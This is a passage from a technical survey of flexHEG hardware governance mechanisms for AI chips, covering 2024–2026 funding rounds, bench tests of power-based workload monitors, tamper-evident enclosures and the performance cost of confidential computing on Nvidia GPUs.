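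Earendil received the most, $1.34 million across its two projects. Companies received about three-quarters of the money and universities most of the rest. All of Tallinn's grants went to companies, and FLI's went to universities and non-profits. The grants to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, are too small to pay for much hardware development.

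The published list gives the purpose of every grant as "general support", in Earendil's case for a named project. Applicants had to specify what they would deliver, but the list does not include those commitments. It therefore does not show whether Amodo Design promised a complete device or one component, or whether anyone took responsibility for making the components work together.

The eligibility rules may later affect whether rival states trust the technology. Companies and individuals had to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia to receive money. Charities elsewhere could apply, but the fund warned that they might face stricter conditions. No Chinese company could take part, although China would be an obvious party to an agreement that relied on these devices.

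### Tallinn's separate grants

Tallinn also funded flexHEG prototyping through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The committee consists of Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters, and it chooses projects itself instead of taking applications. Its list for 2024 includes $500,000 to Saturn Data for prototyping flexHEGs.

The same list has two identical $100,000 entries for Jacob Lagerros and one $200,000 entry for Lightcone Infrastructure, all for "general support of flexHEG prototyping" and all with the Center for Applied Rationality as the receiving entity. They may be three separate grants, but one Lagerros entry could be a duplicate, or the Lightcone entry could cover the same $200,000 as the two Lagerros entries combined. The committee therefore gave between $700,000 and $900,000 for flexHEG prototyping, including the Saturn Data grant.

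With the main flexHEG round, this brings the 2024 total to between $4.8 million and $5 million. Tallinn provided about 70 percent of it, so the early hardware work depended heavily on one donor. The committee's list also includes a single $4 million grant from him, almost as much as the entire flexHEG round, to Mila for a broader program called Safe AI for Humanity.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists its general 2024 round at $19.86 million, nearly five times the flexHEG round. As of May 2026, the announcements included a general round for 2025 but no second flexHEG round. Grantees could have applied to the general round, so the fund may have continued to support the work.

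### Longview's 2025 call

The next large call covered a wider range of technologies. Longview Philanthropy advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered an expected $2 million to $10 million in total, with a deadline of 6 June 2025. Longview uses "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for any change to AI hardware, or to the software running on it, that makes it easier to verify how the hardware is used. It had five priorities:

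- **Designs and prototypes.** These included location checks accurate to about 100 to 500 kilometres, expiring licences for current Nvidia GPUs, limits on outgoing data, and sensors that use power draw, electromagnetic emissions or heat to distinguish training a model from running one.
- **Retrofittable enclosures.** Longview wanted enclosures that fit leading Nvidia GPUs with little loss of performance. Applicants could choose whether to enclose a chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a rack.
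- **Adversarial testing.** Specialists would try to break both new mechanisms and the security features already on chips. Longview particularly wanted to find hardware flaws that a manufacturer could fix only in its next generation of chips.
- **A research organization.** It would have full-time staff and work on building flexHEGs.
- **Workshops and conferences.** These would bring together hardware engineers, cryptographers, AI researchers and government officials.

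The limits on outgoing data are meant to stop the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A leading model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. If all outgoing connections together carried no more than 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need almost six days to copy 500 gigabytes. Such a limit is easy to set in software, but Longview wanted one that would survive an attack by a state or by an employee with privileged access.

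Most of these mechanisms are narrower than a flexHEG, which reflects the call's emphasis on early use. Longview looked for mechanisms that operators could deploy within one to five years, preferably through firmware updates or retrofits. The proposed mechanisms had to work on current leading Nvidia GPUs and have the potential to scale to clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

The 2024 round asked for protection against state attackers in general, but Longview considered covert adversaries the most promising target. It thought that hardware mechanisms were unnecessary for parties with little reason to cheat and would probably fail against a state that broke the rules openly.

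Adversarial testing is probably the most useful addition. The 2024 round accepted proposals to stress-test designs, but the published list does not show whether any grant paid for that. Longview was willing to fund dedicated attack teams, competitions for vetted specialists or competitions open to anyone. Vetted specialists with enough time and equipment would provide much stronger evidence than an open contest that few experts entered, where a device might survive only because nobody capable tried to break it.

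### The planned research organization

Longview offered $2 million to $10 million to start a focused research organization (FRO), a team set up to solve one engineering problem, hoping for working flexHEGs within two to three years. It argued that the hardware, firmware and security problems depend on one another and need specialized engineers working together in one organization.

This responds to a weakness in the 2024 round, which divided its money among several organizations, none of which visibly led the work. A company building an enclosure needs to know how much heat and how many cables must pass through it, which depends on where another team puts the guarantee processor. Separate teams can agree on these details, but somebody has to coordinate them and pay for the redesign when a component does not fit. The 2024 round offered grantees only a "light-touch community" of other flexHEG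 developers.

Longview gave the same range, $2 million to $10 million, for both the whole call and the organization's initial grant. A large initial grant could therefore have left little for the other four priorities, unless donors added more money. Longview still needed founders, preferably with industry experience of complex, security-critical hardware.

As of July 2026, Longview had closed the call, but the call's page named no grantees and there was no public evidence that a new organization had been founded. Longview had planned to decide on full applications within three months of receiving them, so most decisions should have come by early 2026. It may have made grants privately or found no suitable founding team.

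In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple, who co-wrote the 2024 interim report, recommend a similar research initiative with public backing. It would be either an FRO or a program modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency.

### Government money

ARIA has contributed to flexHEG mainly through staff and studies, while its larger programs have other goals. It commissioned the three-part series that includes the technical report by Petrie and Aarne, and the interim report by Petrie and colleagues lists Ammann and Dalrymple as ARIA staff.

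One of them, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). It aims to let AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely on people's behalf. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million, with a deadline of 24 March 2026. ARIA's program description, *Scaling Trust*, includes secure hardware among the building blocks. Some of this research could be useful for flexHEG, but the program does not aim to enforce rules on AI chips.

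The other program, *Safeguarded AI*, reviews proposals quarterly, and the current cycle closes on 31 October 2026. Its earlier call concerned formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. These methods could help parties that distrust each other check a guarantee processor's firmware, although a proof about software would not protect the hardware from physical tampering such as drilling or probing.

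US defence money comes closer to the hardware itself. In *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025), the US Department of Defense lists several projects that resemble parts of a flexHEG:

| Project | Budget | Purpose | Closest part of a flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | $4.8 million | Pair a security component with Nvidia GPUs and confirm that conditions are safe before the GPU handles critical data | Guarantee processor and its control over the accelerator |
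| ARC-V | $7.8 million | Build a security-hardened processor as a small separate chip | Guarantee processor |
| IMCRYPTO | $2.8 million | Encrypt data inside memory, with a target of 5 times the throughput and 60 times less energy for AES-128 | Encrypted links |
| Porous silicon ink | $0.6 million | Improve a reactive, printable ink that physically destroys electronics | Tamper response |

These four projects have a combined budget of $16 million, about four times that of the 2024 flexHEG round. None of them is intended for AI governance. The military wants to protect its own equipment and data from outsiders, including someone who captures a device, while a flexHEG must also resist its owner, who may have years of undisturbed access and control over the power, cooling and network. Using the ink to destroy one captured device may be a sensible military precaution, but triggering it by accident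 in a data center could destroy expensive hardware that its owner was using legitimately.

GUARD is nevertheless a useful budget comparison. Northrop Grumman leads it, the University of Maryland analyses its vulnerabilities, and the research organization Battelle models its security. With $4.8 million, the team expects to take one combination of security component and GPU from TRL 2 or 3 to TRL 5. The 2024 flexHEG round split less money among nine grants and aimed for TRL 6 or 7 within a year. Defence contractors may have higher costs and the projects differ, but the comparison suggests that the fund's target was very optimistic for anything more than a few components.

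The European Commission also has a 2026 research topic on tamper-resistant chips. It covers new processor designs, protection against attacks that exploit signals such as power use, and better ways to trace components through the supply chain. All three would help a guarantee processor, but the topic is about chip security in general.

### Workshops and a hackathon

An August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy had the clearest published result, a paper by O'Gara and colleagues. They submitted it in April 2025 and presented it that July at a technical AI governance workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The paper's list of attacks and open questions is useful for choosing what to fund, but it is not evidence that a mechanism works.

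Apart Research, which organizes AI safety research events, started a weekend hackathon called *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* on 30 January 2026. One of the hackathon's five tracks covered hardware verification and attestation (signed statements from a device about its identity and software). The speakers included Kristian Rönn, a co-founder of the chip-verification startup Lucid Computing, and Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. Each team received $400 in computing credits, and the tracks shared a $2,000 prize pool.

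Apart advertised the hackathon as having more than 500 participants worldwide. In its announcement for the Berkeley site, it also claimed that international verification mechanisms "exist and work" and lacked only practical tools for large-scale use. This was far too optimistic for flexHEG, since no one had shown a complete device resisting a serious attack. The event pages list prizes, job interviews and fellowships but no finished projects. In a weekend, participants could write software or test an idea on a rented GPU, but they had far too little time to build and attack a secure enclosure. The hackathon probably helped flexHEG mainly by recruiting people.

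### What the funding records establish

According to the grant records, donors wanted working prototypes quickly and were willing to commit about $5 million in 2024. The records do not show how much of that money the recipients received or what they produced with it. The records after 2024 are even less informative, because Longview has announced a budget range without naming recipients.

Ansari's 2026 rating of TRL 2 to 3 is near the bottom of the range where the 2024 grantees were supposed to start. This is discouraging, but it is weak evidence that the grants failed, because a literature review can easily miss an unpublished prototype and the open-source exception let some grantees keep their designs private.

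## Bench prototypes of monitors, guarantee processors and enclosures

The most detailed public measurements relevant to flexHEG hardware come from a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia GPU. There is much less evidence on guarantee processors and secure enclosures. Companies already sell components of both for other purposes, but those components were designed for devices that are slower, cooler and less prone to failure than an AI accelerator.

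### Recognizing a workload from its power supply

Petrie and Aarne briefly mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution from outside the accelerator. They value power data because an operator would have to alter the hardware to falsify it, and because different workloads may produce different power patterns. They give no sampling rate or accuracy for the prototype, so their report is not enough to grade it.

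Identifying workloads from power measurements is an older idea than flexHEG. *Recognizing HPC Workloads* (Köhler, Wenzel, Plauth and colleagues, 2021) used external power measurements to identify programs from a supercomputing benchmark suite. Its classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier catches with how often its identifications are right, was 98 percent for one version of the programs and 85 percent for another. But the classifier only had to choose from a list of known programs, and nobody was trying to disguise one as another.

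Amodo Design, which received the largest single grant in the 2024 flexHEG round, now hosts a GPU with measuring equipment for security researchers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used this setup to test whether an outside observer could recognize AI training. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power cables of an Nvidia H200 NVL. The coil senses the magnetic field of a changing current, so it captures changes in power draw but not the overall level.

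The dataset has 930 five-second recordings, taken at 10 million samples per second. They cover 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference (producing answers) and three kinds of training. Another 25 workloads were unrelated to AI.

In each training step, the GPU runs data forward through the model, works backwards to find how the parameters should change, and then updates them. Inference includes only the forward pass. The clearest sign of training is a brief dip in the GPU's power draw during the update, which probably spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory.

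Gargiulo and Kulp used two random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote on an answer. One separates AI work from everything else, and the other separates training from inference. On models left out of the fitting, the classifier was right 97 percent of the time, with an average F1 score of 0.955 over the three classes. The F1 average is a useful check because there were 510 recordings of training and only 170 of inference, so a classifier could have had high overall accuracy while often misjudging inference.

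Keeping only one sample in 256, about 39,000 per second, hardly reduced accuracy, so a practical monitor could probably use much cheaper electronics than the laboratory instrument.

They also recorded training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. When tested on each disguise after being fitted to examples of the other three, a classifier caught at least 99 percent of training in three of the four cases. It did much worse in the fourth until they added a rule to detect the update itself. Four disguises are a small sample of what a determined operator might try.

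A similar classifier can use readings from the GPU's built-in sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU, rather than on a single H200. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings, and could invent them or replay old ones. An external probe controlled by the inspector avoids this problem, but it requires physical access and probably continuous on-site supervision.

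### Checking what the operator has declared

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method, used on an H200 at Amodo Design, that records the work an operator has declared and raises an alarm when the GPU does anything else. A classifier that looks for training, by contrast, may miss training disguised in a way its designers did not foresee.

Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings with a small language model (168 million parameters). The declared work was reading prompts ("prefill"), generating answers ("decode") and sitting idle. An isolation forest fitted only to this work scores how unusual each five-second window is. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and a window that ends up alone after only a few splits scores high.

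The alarm threshold τ is the 95th percentile of window scores from a separate set of recordings of declared work. The windows overlap, with a new one starting every second, and an alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows score above τ.

With complete recordings, τ was 0.629. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes in which the GPU switched from generating answers to hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of these episodes began, so only the other 141 are evidence of fast detection.

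Kimpson reports one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. After such a short test, the true rate during answer generation could be as high as six per hour. Even one false alarm per accelerator every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 accelerators, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter alarms before investigating any of them.

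Mistakes in the recordings can also disable the monitor. When Kimpson used recordings of decode alone, the alarm stayed on for almost all idle time, which would at least alert an inspector. When the model was fitted to decode alone but the threshold recordings still included idle time, idle windows scored high and pushed the threshold τ up to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. An operator who secretly runs training during the recordings can cause the same silent failure.

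An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with real training. The tests should include training that resembles the declared work, because a faulty monitor may still catch obvious cases. The recordings also need to cover several days, because in a smaller check, recordings from a single session led to alarms on 29 percent of decode windows from other days.

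An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI computation. Operators would have to declare and record every legitimate workload, and a commercial data center runs far more than three activities of one small model.

Kimpson's recordings also cast doubt on whether the 97 percent accuracy would hold in other settings. Kimpson applied both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to the new data. One labelled all prefill as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time but missed one hidden training run completely. Differences in sampling and filtering may explain part of this, but both experiments used the same GPU model and the same type of probe. Neither version carried over between these similar setups, so the classifier is not ready to monitor somebody else's data center.

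### One meter for a whole facility

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for training in the power draw of an entire facility, which avoids what would be a large job of fitting a probe to every accelerator. In a large training run, the accelerators compute and exchange results in step, so their combined power draw rises and falls with each step. The method finds the most likely sequence of frequencies over time, which lets it follow this rhythm as it drifts. A meter that takes two readings per second is fast enough.

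In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the method caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. Only one of eight disguises defeated it over short periods, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used this disguise. Small-scale tests suggest that the disguise would multiply the computation needed for training by roughly two to four.

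| Monitor | Accelerator | Data | Main result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026 | Nine types of GPU | Built-in sensors; 152 different workloads | 98% accuracy | Bench demonstration, with readings that the operator could falsify |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | One H200 NVL | External probe; 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy on new models | Bench demonstration |
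| Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026 | None | Simulated facility power | At least 96% of undisguised training caught | Paper design |
| Kimpson, November 2026 | One H200 NVL | External probe; 23.4 hours | All 188 scored episodes caught | Bench demonstration |

These monitors identify the kind of work an accelerator is doing, but a rule such as a limit of 10^26 FLOP depends on the amount of work. Gargiulo and Kulp designed their classifier to ignore the size of the current, so it could not check such a limit. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham study how tightly power draw can bound the amount of hidden computation. The bound becomes much tighter when an inspector can also re-run the declared work.

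The probe on the H200 also misses the current that reaches the card through its PCIe slot. The Accelerated Computing research group at Leiden University dealt with this in a computing cluster by modifying the riser cards that connect the GPUs to the motherboard, so that an open-source instrument called PowerSensor3 could measure the GPUs' power use. The group wanted to reduce energy consumption, so nobody in that project was trying to fool the sensor. PowerSensor3 takes up to 20,000 samples per second, about half the reduced rate that worked for Gargiulo and Kulp, and would need to be tested separately as a workload monitor.

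### OpenTitan as a basis for the guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is supposed to issue a flexHEG's certificates. A power monitor cannot issue them because it has no access to the data entering or leaving the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest surveying open-source designs that the guarantee processor could be built on, and name OpenTitan as an example. Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 to develop a root of trust, a small chip that checks a computer's firmware at startup and protects its keys.

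OpenTitan covers many of the functions on their list. It can refuse unsigned or outdated firmware, perform public-key cryptography and generate random numbers. Two copies of its processor core run the same instructions in lockstep, so a mismatch reveals a fault. Because the design is public, states that distrust each other could study it and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

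Its main limitation is speed. Petrie and Aarne's target for spot checks was 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's output. Even on the slower H100, that fraction is about 10^13 operations per second. OpenTitan's main core, a small 32-bit processor that runs at roughly 100 million cycles per second, performs about 10^8 operations per second, or 100,000 times fewer.

OpenTitan could verify signatures, manage logs and decide whether the accelerator may run, but separate circuits would have to recompute samples of the workload and encrypt network traffic at 800 gigabits per second. The full device would also need enough storage for months of logs and a way to read the accelerator's memory. OpenTitan's use in ordinary computers is therefore at most a bench demonstration of a guarantee processor.

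An FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, might provide the extra speed in a prototype. Petrie and Aarne think it could also be easier to trust, because auditors can inspect its configuration and its regular structure may make hidden physical changes easier to find.

An open design does not prove that a finished chip matches it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single verification technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update could not repair a chip sabotaged during manufacture.

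A team listed in the PL Network directory is designing tamper-proof computing hardware that would check its own use against policies such as export controls. The team claims to have demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other venues, but it gives no measurements, so there is no basis for grading the prototypes.

### A network tap without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the trust problem with a device that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on the links between a data center and the outside world and hash all the data passing through. The operator would keep the data. An inspector could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

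The design relies on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without processing the signal. They let the operator see every hash sent to the inspector and confirm that the inspector's equipment sends out nothing else.

An operator could try to smuggle out information in the timing of data packets or in header fields that can take almost any value. To prevent this, the device would change the timing and overwrite those fields with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the shared random value depends on both.

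The secure network tap remains a paper design, but much of the technology exists. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* reports that optical splitters are commercially available in volume. Stock-trading networks also use FPGA taps that can process and timestamp traffic at 800 gigabits per second or more. Other researchers have repurposed network switches to rewrite packet headers. The next step would be to combine these parts and test them on traffic from an AI data center.

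Even a working tap would do less than an interlock on every accelerator, because it would not stop an undeclared training run. It would only make it hard to get the resulting model out of the building. The site would also need physical surveillance, because a hidden link could bypass the tap. But inspectors would have one perimeter to guard instead of thousands of sealed accelerators.

### Sensors in the enclosure wall

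Sealing individual accelerators requires a way to detect intrusion. One established method is to embed a thin conductor in the enclosure wall, either as a mesh or in a winding pattern. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if the conductor is cut or displaced.

Another method uses radio waves inside the enclosure. The walls and components produce a characteristic response, which a foreign object may alter. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype but note that its builders had tested it only with metal probes.

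The enclosure can also serve as a physically unclonable function (PUF), which generates a secret key from its own physical properties. Tiny manufacturing differences give every conductive mesh slightly different electrical properties, which a circuit measures and converts into a key. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer reproduce the key, sign certificates or decrypt its data.

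A physical unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery, whereas active sensors need one to keep working if somebody disconnects the power. But generating the key from the PUF may take seconds, and active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a secure design might need both. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the accelerator needs the key to run. The key could protect essential firmware, for example, but a single leaked copy of that firmware could undermine the protection on every device.

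TamperSec, another recipient of a 2024 grant, is developing enclosures for AI hardware that include sensor layers and conductive traces. It claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips and can protect both model weights and governance mechanisms. A bench demonstration would need published results showing the number of attempted intrusions, the number detected and the false-alarm rate.

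### Disabling a GPU after an intrusion

Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to disable an accelerator once the sensors detect an intrusion. A voltage surge from capacitors could work as a retrofit. Antifuses, tiny switches that connect permanently when activated, would have to be designed into the chip. Reactive materials on the chip surface are a more experimental option.

A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, described tests of physically destroying an Nvidia P100, an older data-center GPU. The project aimed to show that inexpensive industrial detonators could destroy a chip before an attacker extracted its secrets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the work.

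The speaker described the method as reliable, but only four of the eight listed trials destroyed the chip. One only dislodged it, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. Two of the four successes used other explosives, so detonators destroyed the chip in only two of six trials. The speaker plausibly attributed success to correct placement, but only one listed trial used the recommended arrangement, and one success cannot establish a failure rate.

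This bench test demonstrated only destruction, because the project had not yet connected the explosive to tamper sensors. It also had not developed the containment needed to transport and install such a device without special handling. Without that containment, operators might need permits and specially trained staff. False triggers would also destroy working chips. If the sensors wrongly fired once a year for every 1,000 accelerators, a site with 100,000 would lose 100 annually.

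### Heat and repairs

Certified security modules already use sensors to detect tampering and respond to it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, four devices held the highest US certification, FIPS 140 level 4, all from IBM or Private Machines. Such modules typically protect cryptographic keys and give off far less heat than an AI accelerator.

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must pass through the same barrier that keeps intruders out. If the barrier lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well, which leaves little space for sensors. If the barrier surrounds both, air or liquid has to carry the heat across it.

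For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path into the enclosure. Radio sensors could detect changes to the foam. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a separate loop outside.

The amount of coolant is considerable. The required flow of water is

flow = power / (4,186 × temperature rise),

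where 4,186 is the number of joules needed to warm one kilogram of water by 1°C. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 system could give off 72 × 1,200 = 86,400 watts. If the water warms by 10°C, the flow is 86,400 / 41,860, or about 2 kilograms per second. An enclosure around the whole system would have to let roughly two litres of water in and out every second without leaving room for an attacker's tools.

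Repairs are also difficult because the enclosure should stay sealed for security, yet larger enclosures are more likely to contain a failed part. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of accelerators fail each year. The chance that an enclosure with n accelerators has at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 5 percent for one accelerator, 34 percent for eight and almost 98 percent for 72.

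Spare accelerators would delay the first opening of an enclosure. If an enclosure held 80 accelerators but needed only 72, about four would fail in the first year under the same assumption, and about 15 would fail within four years, almost twice the eight spares. Spares are easier to use in an NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts network routes.

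Smaller enclosures reduce the repair problem but take longer to develop because they must fit each accelerator design more closely. Larger ones can follow standard tray or rack dimensions, but breaking into one gives access to many accelerators.

*Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, a short forum post, considers accelerators kept in something like a military base. There the enclosure could allow maintenance and would not have to work perfectly, because it would only supplement the guards. This makes sense against thieves, but it does not help if the government that runs the base is the party under inspection, unless foreign inspectors are also stationed there permanently.

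### Which adversary the enclosure should stop

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (August 2024) proposed mechanisms intended to withstand tampering "even from state-level adversaries". Longview's 2025 call focused on covert adversaries instead, because Longview doubted that hardware could stop a state acting openly.

Petrie and Aarne take a position between the two. They want tamper response for binding commitments about future use, but their roadmap starts with a tamper-evident enclosure. If a promising defence against openly hostile states emerged, they would make it a separate project. They suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether such a defence is feasible. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

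The disagreement matters because, without tamper response that works against states, states could not make binding commitments to each other about future chip use. Inspections and tamper evidence could still support claims about past use.

The bench results support Longview's priorities for now. Power monitors that sometimes fail can still be useful against a covert adversary, because they make cheating riskier and more expensive. For overt adversaries, the P100 trials address only how to destroy the chip. The harder task is to detect an expert intrusion before the attacker disables the sensors. To test that, an enclosure maker would have to give sealed accelerators to skilled attackers and publish how many they opened without triggering a response.

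## Demonstrations using confidential computing on commercial accelerators

Confidential computing is the part of a flexHEG closest to an existing product. Companies use it to run software on rented machines inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), which prevent the cloud provider from reading or changing their code and data. Since 2023, Nvidia has extended this protection from ordinary processors to data-center GPUs. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial example, Model Vault Encrypted, which hides a customer's prompts and the model's answers from the server's operator.

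A guarantee processor would have to perform some of the same functions as Nvidia's confidential computing, such as proving which software a machine has loaded and encrypting data that enters or leaves the accelerator. But Nvidia designed confidential computing to protect a customer from the owner of the hardware. In a flexHEG agreement, the customer and the owner may be the same AI developer, and the party that needs protection is a foreign government.

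### From power-on to a protected workload

On an H100, the process works as follows.

1. The operator sets a control bit in the GPU's permanent memory and resets the GPU. The reset erases whatever the previous user left there.
2. The GPU starts from a root of trust built into the chip. As Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains, it runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. In confidential mode, it also prevents the host computer from reading most of its registers and its protected memory.
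3. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the server. This requires a processor with a suitable security feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.
4. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, exchanges keys with the GPU and opens an encrypted session.
5. The GPU proves its identity with a private key unique to that chip. The virtual machine checks the matching certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked it.
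6. The GPU sends a signed attestation report containing hashes of its firmware and important settings. A verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each release.
7. If the values match, the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready for use.
8. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the GPU can read. The GPU copies the data into its protected memory, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

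The GPU's report describes the GPU, not the workload. The CPU separately signs a statement about the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. To prove something about a training run, the developer therefore has to include in that software a program that records the relevant facts, and the other party has to examine the program in advance.

Trusting the GPU requires trusting Nvidia, which signs the firmware, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and decides which chips to revoke. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites proprietary components and undocumented functions as obstacles for security researchers. A hospital renting a GPU may accept this dependence on Nvidia, but China would have good reason to reject it for a treaty with the United States.

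Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. This is a problem for flexHEG, since those counters are one proposed way to measure how much computation a chip has performed. A developer mode restores performance debugging, and the attestation report shows when it is on. A flexHEG would need to let an approved meter read the counters while hiding them from everyone else.

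### What it costs on Hopper

Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 and H200 GPUs run calculations at normal speed in confidential mode because data inside the GPU is unencrypted. Confidential mode adds delays mainly when the GPU exchanges data and commands with the host, so the overhead depends on how often a workload does this.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model generated per second when it handled one request at a time. On an H100, confidential mode reduced speed by 6.9 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and 4.6 percent for one with 14 billion, and had no measurable effect for one with 70 billion. On an H200, the reductions were 8.8, 6.2 and 2.3 percent.

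The result for the largest model is less impressive than it looks because the model ran so slowly. Zhu and colleagues compressed it to four bits per parameter to fit it on one H100, and it then generated only about 2.5 tokens per second. At that speed, a few milliseconds of extra delay per token would hardly be noticeable. The same delay would slow a well-tuned large model proportionally more, because it spends less time on each token.

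*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that confidential computing slowed inference more under heavier traffic, in a test on one H100 in Google's cloud. At ten requests per second, Mistral-7B slowed from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second (15.0 percent). At five requests per second, Qwen3-30B-A3B slowed from 994 to 820 (17.5 percent). Wang and colleagues report these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower speed. The first token also took 22 to 28 percent longer to arrive.

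The larger model also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, peaking at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. In normal mode, throughput kept rising until 40 requests were in progress, reaching 1.01 requests per second. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity as a starting point. They switched off Secure Boot on their cloud machine, so the experiment measures speed but does not demonstrate a fully secured system.

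Confidential mode slows a GPU much more when the GPU frequently changes models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that switched between three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41 percent. With a 40-second deadline, the system completed about half of the requests on time in confidential mode, compared with 70 percent in normal mode. Each switch sends a complete set of weights through the encrypted connection. A training run that keeps one model on its GPUs would mostly avoid this slowdown.

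### Where the time goes on Blackwell

The most detailed measurements are from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares confidential and normal mode on the same server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, but describe their setup in enough detail for others to repeat most of the tests.

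They found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds whenever the host submits work to a GPU. This gives a simple estimate:

extra time per step ≈ submissions per step × 12 microseconds.

vLLM, a common program for running language models, makes about 185 submissions for each step of text generation. If each submission adds 12 microseconds, a step should take about 2.2 milliseconds longer. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, an increase of 2.28 milliseconds that reduced output by a third.

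The formula was less accurate in Asad and Grunseid's own synthetic test, where it predicted an extra 2.2 milliseconds for 181 submissions but the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds. They also measured about 31 microseconds per submission with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, so the formula's 12 microseconds is best treated as a minimum.

Software can avoid much of this delay by recording a sequence of GPU operations as a "CUDA graph" and submitting the whole sequence at once. In the synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

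Another delay occurs when the host reads each generated token. Normally the GPU can keep working during the read, but confidential mode makes it wait. An 8-billion-parameter model running on standard software lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid moved the reading to a separate worker thread, which restored the time per token to normal. With this and other changes, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1 percent in one set of tests and a median of 1.2 percent in another, with a worst case of 6.5 percent. The second model was much larger, so the smaller loss should not be credited entirely to the software changes.

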